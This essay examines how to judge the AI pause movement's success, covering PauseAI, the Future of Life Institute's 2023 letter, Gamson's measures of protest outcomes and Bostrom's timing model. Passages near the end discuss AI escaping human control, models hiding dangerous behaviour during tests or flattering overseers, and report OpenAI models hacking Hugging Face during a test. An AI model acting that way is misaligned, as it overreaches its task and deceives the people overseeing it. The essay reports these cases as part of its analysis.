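# How to judge whether the movement to pause AI has succeeded

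## The movement to pause AI and what it has asked for

The movement to pause AI is a loose alliance of campaign groups, researchers and volunteers who want companies and governments to halt the training of more powerful AI systems, either for a fixed time or until someone can show that the next ones will be safe. It formed in the spring of 2023, a few months after the chatbot ChatGPT introduced this kind of software to the general public. Its members disagree about how long a halt should last, which systems it should cover and which protest tactics are acceptable, but they share the belief that the leading AI companies do not know how to control what they are building.

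### What a halt would stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Developers build these systems by training a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Software compares each guess with the actual next word and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later guesses. Tens of thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months over trillions of words. Developers then train the network further on conversations, computer code and practical tasks, rewarding the outputs they want.

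Because developers do not write an AI model's abilities into it line by line, they have to test it after training to learn what it can do, and they may miss things. A company that trains a larger model than any before it therefore cannot confidently predict what the model will be able to do or whether it will pursue the goals its makers intended. The most worried campaigners think a system far more capable than people, with goals somewhat different from ours, could escape human control and cause human extinction. Others worry more about propaganda, lost jobs or the power that a few firms would gain.

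Campaigners mainly target training, and products only secondarily, because once a model is trained, it is a file that thieves can copy and its owner can use internally without releasing it. Training is also hard to hide, since it takes buildings full of chips and the electricity to run them.

PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, the campaign group's account of how it plans to reach its goal, says that 86 percent of AI researchers believe the control problem is real and important. Even if that figure is accurate, it doesn't show how many researchers want a pause, because a researcher can believe the problem is real and important and still want to keep training AI models.

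### The organisations

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a widely signed appeal for a pause, and in 2025 it published another for a ban. The cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and two colleagues founded the institute in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, including nuclear weapons and biotechnology. It had an endowment of about $666 million in 2021 and lobbies in Washington, in Brussels and at the United Nations.

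PauseAI is a volunteer movement with local groups in several countries. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, started it in Utrecht in May 2023, putting his job as chief executive of a software firm on hold. Its members protest, write to politicians and try to meet them. PauseAI US does similar work among American voters and in Congress. Despite the shared name, it is a separate organisation with its own leadership, and neither group is responsible for the other's actions.

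Stop AI, formed in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. ControlAI, a nonprofit based in London, works mostly through legislators. It briefs them on the danger and asks them to support binding rules against superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks.

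The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, spent most of its history doing technical research on how to make a very capable AI pursue the right goals. Its leaders came to think that this research would not be finished in time, and turned to arguing publicly for an international halt.

No single body speaks for all six, so anyone judging whether "the movement" has succeeded has to specify whose demand they mean. A well-enforced law against superintelligence would give ControlAI most of what it wants but fall well short of PauseAI's demand that all frontier development stop.

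### How the demand changed

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. Within days, Yudkowsky objected that the letter did not go far enough. He argued that solving the control problem might take decades and that the halt should have no end date.

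PauseAI, founded two months later, also dropped the fixed time limit. It wants a worldwide halt to frontier development "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". Under the letter's terms, a laboratory could have started again after six months without proving anything, unless governments had stepped in by then, whereas PauseAI would let nobody start again until the proof exists. Because PauseAI also requires democratic control, a system that was demonstrably safe but controlled by one company alone would still fail its condition. PauseAI proposes that an international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, administer the pause and allow training only where developers could guarantee safety.

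In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed alongside the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Aguirre said the matter was urgent because superintelligence might be only one or two years away.

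The institute widened the programme again in March 2026 with the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*. It called for the prohibition and several other measures, including compulsory safety tests before companies release AI products to consumers and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Its backers included a teachers' union and a group of Christian leaders.

The demands went from six months to a condition to a ban, becoming stricter in duration but narrower in coverage. The 2023 letter would have stopped work on every model beyond GPT-4, whereas a company could comply with the 2025 statement while training models much stronger than GPT-4, provided they fell short of superintelligence. It also became harder to tell whether the demand had been met. Anyone with a calendar could have checked a six-month pause, but someone has to decide which scientists count towards "broad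 scientific consensus" and how much support amounts to "strong public buy-in", and the 2025 statement left both questions open.

Campaigners, journalists and companies often use *pause*, *slowdown* and *ban* interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. A *pause* is a halt to training more powerful AI systems, for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. A *slowdown* is slower frontier development without a full halt. Longer safety tests between models or a shortage of chips would cause one. A *ban* is a legal prohibition on building a certain kind of system. A ban can include a condition for lifting it, as the 2025 statement does, which makes it resemble an open-ended pause on a narrower class of systems. A slowdown alone satisfies none of the demands described above, but it may still serve their purpose if it gives safety researchers and governments time they would otherwise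 lack. Much of the disagreement over the movement's record comes from this difference between meeting the demands and serving their purpose.

### Two routes to a pause

Of these groups, PauseAI gives an unusually explicit account of how a halt could come about. It starts from the obstacle that the first company or country to build a more powerful system stands to gain a great deal, so each has a reason to continue even if its own staff understand the risk. PauseAI concludes that nobody should expect a single country to pause, and that only an international pause would hold.

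One way to get a pause is through a treaty. PauseAI says that a small group of countries usually starts treaty negotiations, often at a summit, and that others join later. It cites as precedents the international bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. Members of the group protested outside the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Governments at the summit signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for catastrophic harm from AI. Meindertsma considered the declaration a small first step and said that only binding treaties would be enough.

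The bans on blinding lasers and CFCs show that states can agree to give up a technology, but they are weaker evidence that states would give up AI, because the countries that signed had less to lose. No army depended on blinding lasers, and chemical firms were close to having substitutes for CFCs. By PauseAI's own description, whoever leads in AI stands to gain economic and strategic power, which gives a government a motive to stay outside a treaty, or to sign and cheat.

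The other route to a pause is through the supply of chips. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips that developers use for training, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML to print the circuits. PauseAI argues that if any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to pause. Its volunteers would therefore lobby these companies and the governments that have leverage over them. This approach is attractive because a decision by the Dutch or Taiwanese government might have the same effect as a treaty among dozens of states.

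This argument is overstated, however. Google trains its models largely on chips of its own design, and Huawei supplies Chinese developers with Chinese-made chips, so some laboratories could continue if only Nvidia stopped. TSMC and ASML would be harder to do without. But companies could still train models on the chips already in their data centres and look for ways to use them more efficiently. A halt in new supply would cap the growth of computing power and so slow AI development, possibly severely, well before it amounted to a pause.

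Both routes are long, and PauseAI's everyday work consists of earlier steps: recruiting members, holding protests, writing to politicians and informing the public. Until a treaty exists, an observer can judge the group only by these steps and their results.

### How sociologists score a movement

Scholars of protest have often found success hard to define, and *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, lists some of the reasons. Groups within a movement disagree about goals, and the goals change as circumstances do. A movement may win only some of what it wanted, or cause changes it never intended. At least the first two of these reasons already apply to the campaign to pause AI.

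The best-known attempt to answer this question systematically is *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), by the American sociologist William Gamson. Gamson wanted to test the pluralist view that the American political system is open to any group that organises and bargains. He drew a random sample of 53 from the hundreds of groups that had challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945, traced each one's history and scored it on two measures. According to Giugni's *The outcomes of social movements* (1994), the first measure was acceptance, or whether the group's antagonists came to treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". The second was new advantages, or whether the people for whom the group campaigned gained something during the challenge or in its aftermath.

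A movement can succeed on one measure and fail on the other, which is why Gamson used both. Combining them gives four possible outcomes. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from Gamson's own scoring. The last two draw on a list of movement failures in Kolb's *Protest and Opportunities*.

| Outcome | Acceptance | New advantages | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | Yes | Yes | After the sit-down strike at Flint, Michigan, in 1937, General Motors recognised the car workers' union and raised pay. |
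| Preemption | No | Yes | Congress passed Social Security in 1935 but rejected the Townsend movement and its pension plan. |
| Co-optation | Yes | No | Environmental groups sat as accredited observers at UN climate talks while governments stayed deadlocked over effective measures. |
| Collapse | No | No | Opponents of the Iraq war marched in very large numbers in early 2003, and the invasion went ahead. |

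The Townsend movement resembles the movement to pause AI. It began in 1934 by demanding 200 dollars a month for every American aged sixty or over, paid for by a sales tax. Congress never enacted the plan, but the movement influenced the passage of the Social Security Act in 1935, and old people gained substantially. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* describes this as failure by the movement's own narrow standard and leaves open whether it was a success. Gamson would answer that it depends on which measure is used.

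The choice also changes the totals. Of the 53 groups, 58 percent, or about 31, won acceptance, new advantages or both. In a review of research on nonviolent action, Fuller counts a group as successful only if it achieved most or all of the advantages it sought, which lowers the share to 49 percent, or about 26 groups. So about five groups succeeded only in the sense that their opponents agreed to deal with them.

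Gamson also looked at what the successful groups had in common. According to the summary in *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998), groups did better if they had a single demand, were centralised, had formal rules and avoided splits. Disruptive tactics, even violent ones, were also associated with success. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data in 1980 and found that organisation and tactics made no difference, and that national crises largely determined when groups won. Other scholars who reanalysed the data mostly sided with Gamson, but the dispute remains open. Gamson's results are therefore too uncertain to show that PauseAI's one demand is a better strategy than the long list in the 2026 declaration. The dispute is about what causes success, so a reader can accept Goldstone's criticism and still use the two measures of success.

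Critics complained that Gamson did not separate what a group objectively gained from what its members felt they had gained, and that trade unions made up a large part of the sample. The second complaint bears directly on AI because the pause movement, unlike a union seeking higher wages for its members, campaigns on behalf of everyone, including people who would rather have the next model sooner. Its ultimate aim is to prevent a catastrophe, and nobody can observe prevention in the way they can observe a wage. The practical course is to score new advantages against the movement's stated demands and to treat the prevention of catastrophe as a separate test.

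Acceptance is also hard to judge, because the movement has more than one antagonist. A senator may invite campaigners to give advice while the companies go on as before. Some outcomes fit neither measure well. Giugni (2008), in *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements*, compares Gamson's scheme with one by the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt, who keeps similar categories and adds a third for changes in the conditions under which a movement acts, such as the fall of a government. An international AI agency with power over training might belong in this third category, because it would outlast any particular pause and change later arguments about pausing.

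Using these measures, two observers can look at the same events and disagree without either making a mistake. One judges the movement by its demand of March 2023 and concludes that it plainly failed to win new advantages, because the laboratories did not stop for six months, governments imposed no moratorium, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025. The other concludes that the movement won acceptance unusually quickly, because the majority leader of the US Senate invited the Future of Life Institute to advise senators within seven months of the letter, and members of Congress have since introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. In Gamson's table, acceptance without a pause would be classed as co-optation, which the first observer might find too generous and the second too harsh. The classification changes if the new AI safety laws count as advantages.

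## Success as getting what was asked for: the 2023 open letter

The simplest way to judge a movement is to check whether it got what it asked for. By this literal test, a movement succeeds if the people it addressed meet its demand as originally worded, whatever their reasons and whether or not any good comes of it. The open letter of March 2023 suits this test well because it is short and dated, and most of its requests are specific enough to check.

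### The letter's terms

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) chiefly asks for a halt of at least six months, with a government moratorium as the fallback. It also asks that the pause start immediately, be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors".

The rest of the letter sets out work to be done during the pause. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers strengthen regulation through measures such as new authorities, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for synthetic material, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

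The letter bears the date 22 March 2023, so the six months ended on 22 September.

| Condition | What the letter required | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | All laboratories able to train beyond GPT-4 | No leading laboratory agreed to pause | Not met |
| When | Immediately | Nobody stopped in response | Not met |
| How long | At least six months | There was no joint halt of any length | Not met |
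| Capability | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | OpenAI was apparently not training a successor, but Google was training Gemini | Not met |
| Verification | A halt that outsiders could check | Nobody set up a means of checking | Not met |
| If companies refused | A government moratorium | No government imposed one | Not met |
| Use of the time | Shared safety protocols under independent audit | Companies made voluntary commitments to the White House | Not met |
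| Regulation | A list of new institutions and rules, with no deadline | Governments adopted some of them within a year | Partly met |

The first six conditions describe a single thing, a joint halt, and only work together, so it would be a mistake to score this as half a point out of eight. The institute argued that competition kept the companies from stopping. If one company had stopped alone, or if its rivals had been unable to check that it had, the race would have gone on with a different leader.

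The letter's requests for regulation can be met separately, since a liability law is useful even without a new authority. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), the institute's one-year review, listed President Biden's executive order on sharing safety test results, the Bletchley declaration and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. It also listed what was still missing, including independent audits, liability and public funding for safety research. Because the letter set no deadline for regulation, later laws can still count towards meeting those requests. But it asked for the pause to start immediately, so the much shorter halts that individual companies announced in 2026 came three years too late.

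### Near misses

The letter's request on capability was arguably met in part. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher who had signed the letter, wrote in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* that GPT-5 was essentially the only thing the letter proposed to pause, and that it did seem to be on pause. He was relying on testimony to the US Senate in May 2023 by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months.

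He did not say why. Marcus guessed that preliminary tests had disappointed the company and that it did not want to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a weak successor. The testimony neither supports nor rules out that guess, and Marcus also misdated GPT-4's release to November 2022 instead of March 2023. But if he was roughly right, OpenAI did part of what the letter asked for commercial reasons.

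The literal test would wrongly count such an accident as a success. That flaw does not affect the result here, because OpenAI was only one of the key actors. At its developer conference in May 2023, Google announced that it was training its next model, Gemini. In December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the benchmarks it had used. Google did not publish the exact training dates, but it is hard to see how all of that work could have fallen outside the six months. Also, no one outside OpenAI could verify what Altman told the Senate.

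The letter's supporters on the day of its release did include people who ran AI companies, such as Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture (Kahn, 2023). But neither company had a model near the level of GPT-4, so neither had to stop anything to comply.

Elon Musk, the more awkward case, signed in March and launched an AI company, xAI, in July, with more than two months of the proposed pause still to run (Fortune, 2023). Critics understandably found this hypocritical, but founding a company broke none of the letter's terms, and xAI's first model, released in November, was weaker than GPT-4. Musk's conduct is some evidence of how much the pause mattered to him, but it reveals very little about whether anyone met the demand.

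### What full compliance would have been worth

In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, written within days of the letter's release, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected a six-month pause to have very little effect on the pace of progress, even if every laboratory stopped. Companies could still collect data, refine GPT-4 and connect it to other software. They could use the idle chips for their existing models, then train a successor half a year later using methods that had improved for nearly all of that time.

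Zvi thought the laboratories could have met the letter's demand in full while doing almost nothing directly about the danger. He supported the letter anyway because he valued the precedent. Companies that had stopped together once would have more reason to trust one another the next time, when stopping might matter more.

Yudkowsky wanted a halt with no end date. He wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but he refused to sign the letter. In his view, a six-month pause would have met the letter's demand but still failed to prevent catastrophe.

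The text of the Future of Life Institute's letter also poses a difficulty, because it combines the six-month request with a principle that has no time limit. Under that principle, developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. A laboratory that stopped in March and started again in September without that confidence would have satisfied the request but violated the principle. Zvi's biggest worry about the letter was that this burden of proof came close to a ban.

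Anyone who applies the literal test therefore has to choose which sentence is the demand. The six-month request is the better choice, because the Future of Life Institute itself presented it as the demand. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes the letter as calling for a pause "for 6 months", omitting the words "at least".

### What the signatories wanted

The goal used so far is the one stated in the letter. Success could also be judged by what the signatories or organisers wanted, which may not have been exactly what the letter requested.

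For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), questioned some of the signatories directly as part of a course. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, and added nearly every early signatory from MIT in the hope of more replies. Their 143 emails led to 37 contributions, and they spoke personally with 21 signatories, mostly in late April and early May 2023.

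Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed had expected one. Several did not agree with the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

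They signed for the effect they thought it might have on others. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be careful, since a firm that slows down alone risks losing to its competitors. Others hoped to influence regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave predictably in new situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulation, even if the moratorium failed.

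The sample is small and far from random. About a quarter of those approached took part, and the institute had personally recruited many of the early signatories before publication. They were mostly academics, and their motives may differ from those of the tens of thousands who signed later. People with reservations may also have been more eager to explain themselves. The study cannot be used to estimate what share of all signatories expected a pause. But it does show that doubt about the pause was common among those who gave the letter its authority, and that people expressed it while most of the six months remained.

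People can want a pause without expecting one. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer at Google, wrote in his blog post *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter* (3 April 2023) that confidence that the pause would happen was not among his reasons. He signed because he agreed with the letter and thought the actions it proposed would probably do good. James Koppel, whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, believed that nobody could safely develop anything beyond GPT-4. People like these did not get what they wanted when the laboratories carried on, even if they had predicted it.

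Judged by the signatories' own goals, the letter had mixed results. Signatories who wanted public attention got it, but those who wanted a pause did not. Those who wanted to make companies more cautious have weaker evidence of success. Peter Reiner, a neuroscientist among the interviewees, believed in April 2023 that companies had slowed down, though he admitted that nobody could know. A year after the letter, Aguirre concluded that they had, if anything, sped up.

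Musk named yet another goal. At a conference in Paris in June 2023, he said he had not thought anyone would agree to a pause but wanted to say "for the record" that they should (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). That may be a good reason to sign a letter, but we can't use it to judge whether the letter succeeded, because signing achieves the goal whatever happens afterward.

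### What the organisers wanted

When the six months ended, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, gave several interviews about the letter's purpose. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that his "key goal" had been to make worry about AI legitimate. Many people were anxious, he said, but kept quiet for fear of looking like Luddites. He also said he had never expected an immediate pause, and The Guardian (2023) reported him saying the same that week.

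Jaan Tallinn, another founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave a similar reason in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). He said he had supported the letter to make AI experts' growing fears known and to see how people responded.

If the goal was to make the concern respectable, the letter did well. Within six months, senators were holding hearings on the subject and the British government was preparing an international summit. So the letter failed if judged by its text, had mixed results if judged by the signatories' motives, and succeeded if judged by Tegmark's account of his own motives. Which verdict deserves most weight depends largely on whether Tegmark's account describes what the organisers wanted in March or what they had come to value by September.

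One argument for the softer goal is that demands are opening bids. A union that asks for a ten percent raise and settles for five has not failed. Some people read the letter this way from the start. Mollman quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who said on a podcast in March 2023 that its backers had probably intended it as "a conversation starter".

The comparison with a union is imperfect because unions usually ask for more than they will accept, whereas the six-month pause in the letter was much less than some supporters wanted. Those supporters had compromised before any bargaining began. Leahy, who signed the letter, later described this habit among people worried about AI. Leahy and Gabe wrote that too many of the people they had spoken to thought a halt to progress would be great but infeasible, and so, to be taken seriously, campaigned for something milder.

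If the letter was a bid in a negotiation, its success also depends on reaching a settlement. The closest was the set of voluntary safety commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in the summer of 2023. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, dismissed them as "not nearly up to the task" in an interview for Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*. The organisers therefore did not consider the commitments an acceptable settlement.

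The deeper objection is that organisers who choose their goal after they know the result can always choose something that happened. They could have called the letter a success if it had stopped the laboratories or if it had only started a debate. If the debate had died out too, they could have said that they wanted to put a warning on record. Tegmark need not have been dishonest, because people's memories of their own priorities shift towards what worked, and within six months they can easily confuse what they hoped for with what they expected.

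The best evidence to settle the matter would be private documents from before publication, such as planning notes, funding requests or emails inviting people to sign. If they described the pause as a way to start a debate, or defined success as a certain amount of public discussion, they would confirm Tegmark's account. It would also help to know whether the institute had prepared for the laboratories to agree. An organisation that expected a halt would have needed a way to measure whether a model was "more powerful than GPT-4" and a way to inspect data centres. The letter contains neither, though it may have been written in a hurry.

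The public evidence is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ, dated 31 March 2023, says the "central hope" is that the competing companies will pause and use the time to coordinate. It adds that the letter and the proposed pause could help "channel the political will" for regulation, which would take longer than six months. It also says the letter gave voice to an undercurrent of concern, much as Tegmark would put it in September. Both goals were therefore present within days of the letter's release, but in March the pause came first, and that order later changed.

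This evidence is limited because the institute described the FAQ as a live document that it would keep updating. A copy archived that week would be firmer proof of what it thought in March. But other evidence from the time agrees with it. In a podcast interview recorded a few hours before the letter came out, Tegmark argued that a coordinated global pause was the only chance of making the necessary changes. The letter also asked for more than a debate, because it called for a government moratorium, a stronger measure than the voluntary pause, if companies refused.

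The organisers most likely wanted a pause, thought it improbable, and expected asking for one to do some good even if they did not get it. Tegmark's statement that he never expected an immediate pause fits this reading well, though his claim that legitimacy was the *key* goal fits less well. The Decoder noted that in the same round of interviews he called the letter a success and still insisted that companies stop making models more powerful until they could meet agreed safety standards.

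Organisers can avoid this problem by stating the softer goal in advance. In 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter about pacing frontier development. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised them for distinguishing between laying the groundwork for a future intervention and demanding one immediately. An observer can check whether anyone has laid that groundwork, and if nobody has, the signatories cannot claim they only wanted a conversation.

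### How others scored the letter

Journalists who looked back at the letter in the autumn of 2023 all agreed that no pause had taken place. They disagreed about how much that mattered, mainly because they judged the letter against different goals.

Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) said bluntly that the letter "didn't work" and that the pause had been more like a starting gun. The letter did fail on the literal test of getting what it asked for, but some of Gizmodo's evidence is irrelevant. It counted the rush of companies adding chatbots and image generators to their products, which the letter never asked anyone to stop. The letter also didn't start the race. As Struckman and Kupiec recalled, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced in February 2023 that "a race starts today", several weeks before the letter appeared.

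*MIT Technology Review* addressed whether the letter got the pause it asked for in one sentence and gave the rest of its article to Tegmark. In the copy that AIPressRoom published as *Six months on from the "pause" letter*, he says the letter successfully shifted the range of opinions that people felt safe expressing, but the companies were "still going full steam ahead" and the United States had no meaningful regulation. This is more candid than claiming only the success.

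Axios also gave a mixed verdict, saying the organisers had failed to win a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to slow AI down. It cited voters' worries in opinion polls, the White House commitments and the work of foreign regulators as evidence. Aguirre's own goal had shifted from a pause to a slowdown, in the terms set out earlier. He told Axios he was hopeful that the British summit process was the best bet for "slowing down" AI development, which Axios called a subtle reframing of the original six-month goal.

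Even if the letter's goal was to start a debate, the attention it drew could make its concern widely known without making it respectable. In the same article, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, accused the letter's backers of "virtue signaling" and said they had lost credibility with the developers whose cooperation they would need. Hoffman had a commercial interest, but Marcus, who had no such obvious interest, reported a related problem. He was glad the letter had opened the conversation but mildly regretted signing it, because people kept misreading it as hype or as a call to ban all AI research.

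The institute's one-year review is harsher than Tegmark's interviews. Aguirre began with the headlines and the global debate, but he did not treat them as the measure of success. He wrote that companies had admitted the danger and had not paused, that regulation had advanced more slowly than the technology, and that the letter's proposals were more urgent than ever. Because Aguirre was an organiser, this is some evidence that the institute had wanted more than a conversation, though saying so was not quite against its interests. A campaign group that has just published a letter benefits from showing that it mattered, but a year later, when the group is asking legislators to act, it benefits from showing how much remains undone.

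## Success as preventing catastrophe

PauseAI wrote in mid-2026 that its ultimate goal is to prevent catastrophe and that a pause is a means to that end. It would back a better means if one appeared, but it thinks a movement needs one clear demand to organise around. Since a pause could fail to prevent catastrophe, and catastrophe could be prevented without one, winning a pause is not the measure of success here. The movement achieves its ultimate aim if it helps to prevent a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control to AI.

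### Four ways it could turn out

| Outcome | Possible explanations | What it would show about the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, no catastrophe | The pause gave people time to make AI safe, or no catastrophe was coming | It won its demand, but the outcome alone cannot show whether it prevented anything |
| Pause, catastrophe | The pause was too short, too late or badly enforced, or it made matters worse | It won its demand and failed in its aim |
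| No pause, no catastrophe | The danger was small, other safety measures worked, or humanity was lucky | It lost its demand, and either its warnings were mistaken or they helped in some other way |
| No pause, catastrophe | The danger was real and nothing stopped it | It failed in both |

In the last case, the campaigners would have been right about the danger but would have failed to prevent it. The disaster would not prove that a pause would have worked, since a country outside the agreement might have built the same system a year later. A pause that was followed by a catastrophe might not be a total failure, because delaying the catastrophe by ten years would have given billions of people ten more years of life.

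If there were no pause and no catastrophe, that would not show that the campaigners had been wrong. If the risk had been 20 percent, there would have been no catastrophe four times out of five. The campaign might also have helped without winning a pause, for example if it led governments to fund safety research as a milder alternative. Many people would still conclude that the campaigners had been wrong, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists their loss of credibility among the ways a push for a pause could backfire.

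### Why nobody can score it yet

As of December 2026, the world is in the third row, with no general pause and no catastrophe, but this result is provisional. Campaigners mainly fear systems far more capable than people, so humanity's survival alongside weaker ones is little evidence either way about whether they are right. The test also has no end date. A catastrophe would settle part of the question, but the absence of one so far doesn't rule out a later one.

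Even waiting would not fully solve the problem, because the better a pause works, the less its results can show that it was needed. Suppose that under one theory the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent without a pause and 10 percent with one, while under a rival theory it is 1 percent either way. Governments impose a pause and no catastrophe follows. That result had a 90 percent chance under the first theory and a 99 percent chance under the second, so someone who had thought the theories equally likely should now give the first one 48 percent, a slight shift towards thinking the pause unnecessary. If there had been no pause and still no catastrophe, their confidence in the first theory should have fallen to 34 percent.

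American nuclear power shows how hard it is to count the catastrophes that a restriction has prevented. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, writes that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, and that the commission achieved this by letting almost nobody build a plant. This leaves out the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which released little radiation. Nobody can tell from this record how many accidents strict regulation prevented, because companies never built the plants that might have had them.

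Some averted disasters do leave evidence. Scientists measured the damage to the ozone layer before governments banned CFCs, and they have since measured its slow recovery. Researchers could similarly check whether dangerous behaviour by AI systems becomes rarer in tests. That would help, but a system capable of taking control might also be able to hide dangerous behaviour during tests.

An observer who wants an answer now has to ask whether the movement has made catastrophe less likely. A pause makes it less likely only if advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, time without more powerful systems lowers that risk, and an achievable pause would provide that time.

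### The risk from advanced AI

Much of the argument took shape in September 2023, when the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good they can, hosted a debate on pausing AI. According to Alexander, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause was possible or would help. One participant, the policy researcher David Manheim, concluded that they differed mostly in their predictions and much less in their values.

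Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, was the most optimistic about the technology. Developers can read and adjust every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. A secret plan to kill people would not help a model win human approval, so Belrose expected training to weaken any such plan. Others replied that training might just as well produce a model that flatters the people who have power over it while keeping different goals.

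Events in 2026 favour the pessimists on one point, which is that a company able to inspect everything inside a network may still not notice what its models are doing. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* recounts that OpenAI discovered only afterwards that models in training had had access for months to what amounted to a shared message board. The hack is weaker evidence that AI would try to take over, because a model that hacks too widely in a hacking test may be pursuing its assigned task too far.

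Other sceptics see AI as a normal technology that will spread slowly. They argue that regulation already strongly limits how fast AI can be adopted where mistakes could do serious harm, as in medicine. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* counters with the example of a hugely influential website that had just released an untested update. One careless release does not refute a claim about hospitals. But the sceptics' argument leaves out much of what campaigners fear, which is what a model might do inside the company building it, before any medical device regulator has seen it. The attack on Hugging Face began in that kind of setting.

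### What extra time is worth

A pause could come too early to help safety research. Belrose argued that it would force researchers to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, which were already fairly well behaved. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and Belrose thought their theories did little good and may have misled the field. The researcher Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom's early work got some things right and even described something like the direction research later took.

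This objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023, because a pause today would leave researchers with far more capable models, including agents that misbehave in ways worth studying. But the general point still holds, because the most informative system to study is always the one developers have yet to build. Some people in the debate therefore preferred what Alexander calls a surgical pause, which would start just before AI became dangerous and last as long as the leading developer could wait without losing its lead.

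Bostrom has since turned this idea into a mathematical model. He assumes that once developers have a system capable of general human-level work, they can make it safer very quickly for weeks or months, fairly quickly for about another year, and then more and more slowly. Under those assumptions, the best plan is often to build such a system fast and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, and Bostrom has no measurements of how fast safety improves on a system that does not yet exist.

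A late pause also requires someone to recognise the right moment. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* calls pausing too late the most likely failure, and notes that a treaty could take many years to arrange. If the danger is real, pausing too late could do far more harm than pausing too early. An early pause has a hidden risk too, because people who come to think it was pointless may refuse another when they need it. The approved training runs in PauseAI's proposal would answer part of the research objection.

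Time also has a price. Bostrom objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette. He thinks a better comparison is risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In his simplest timing model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk from AI is above

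(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is people's yearly risk of death now, *m*₁ is their risk after superintelligence succeeds, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 percent and *m*₁ at 0.07 percent. If safety work removes a tenth of the danger each year, the threshold is about 19 percent. People facing a 50 percent chance of extinction should then wait about nine years, and people facing 15 percent should not wait at all.

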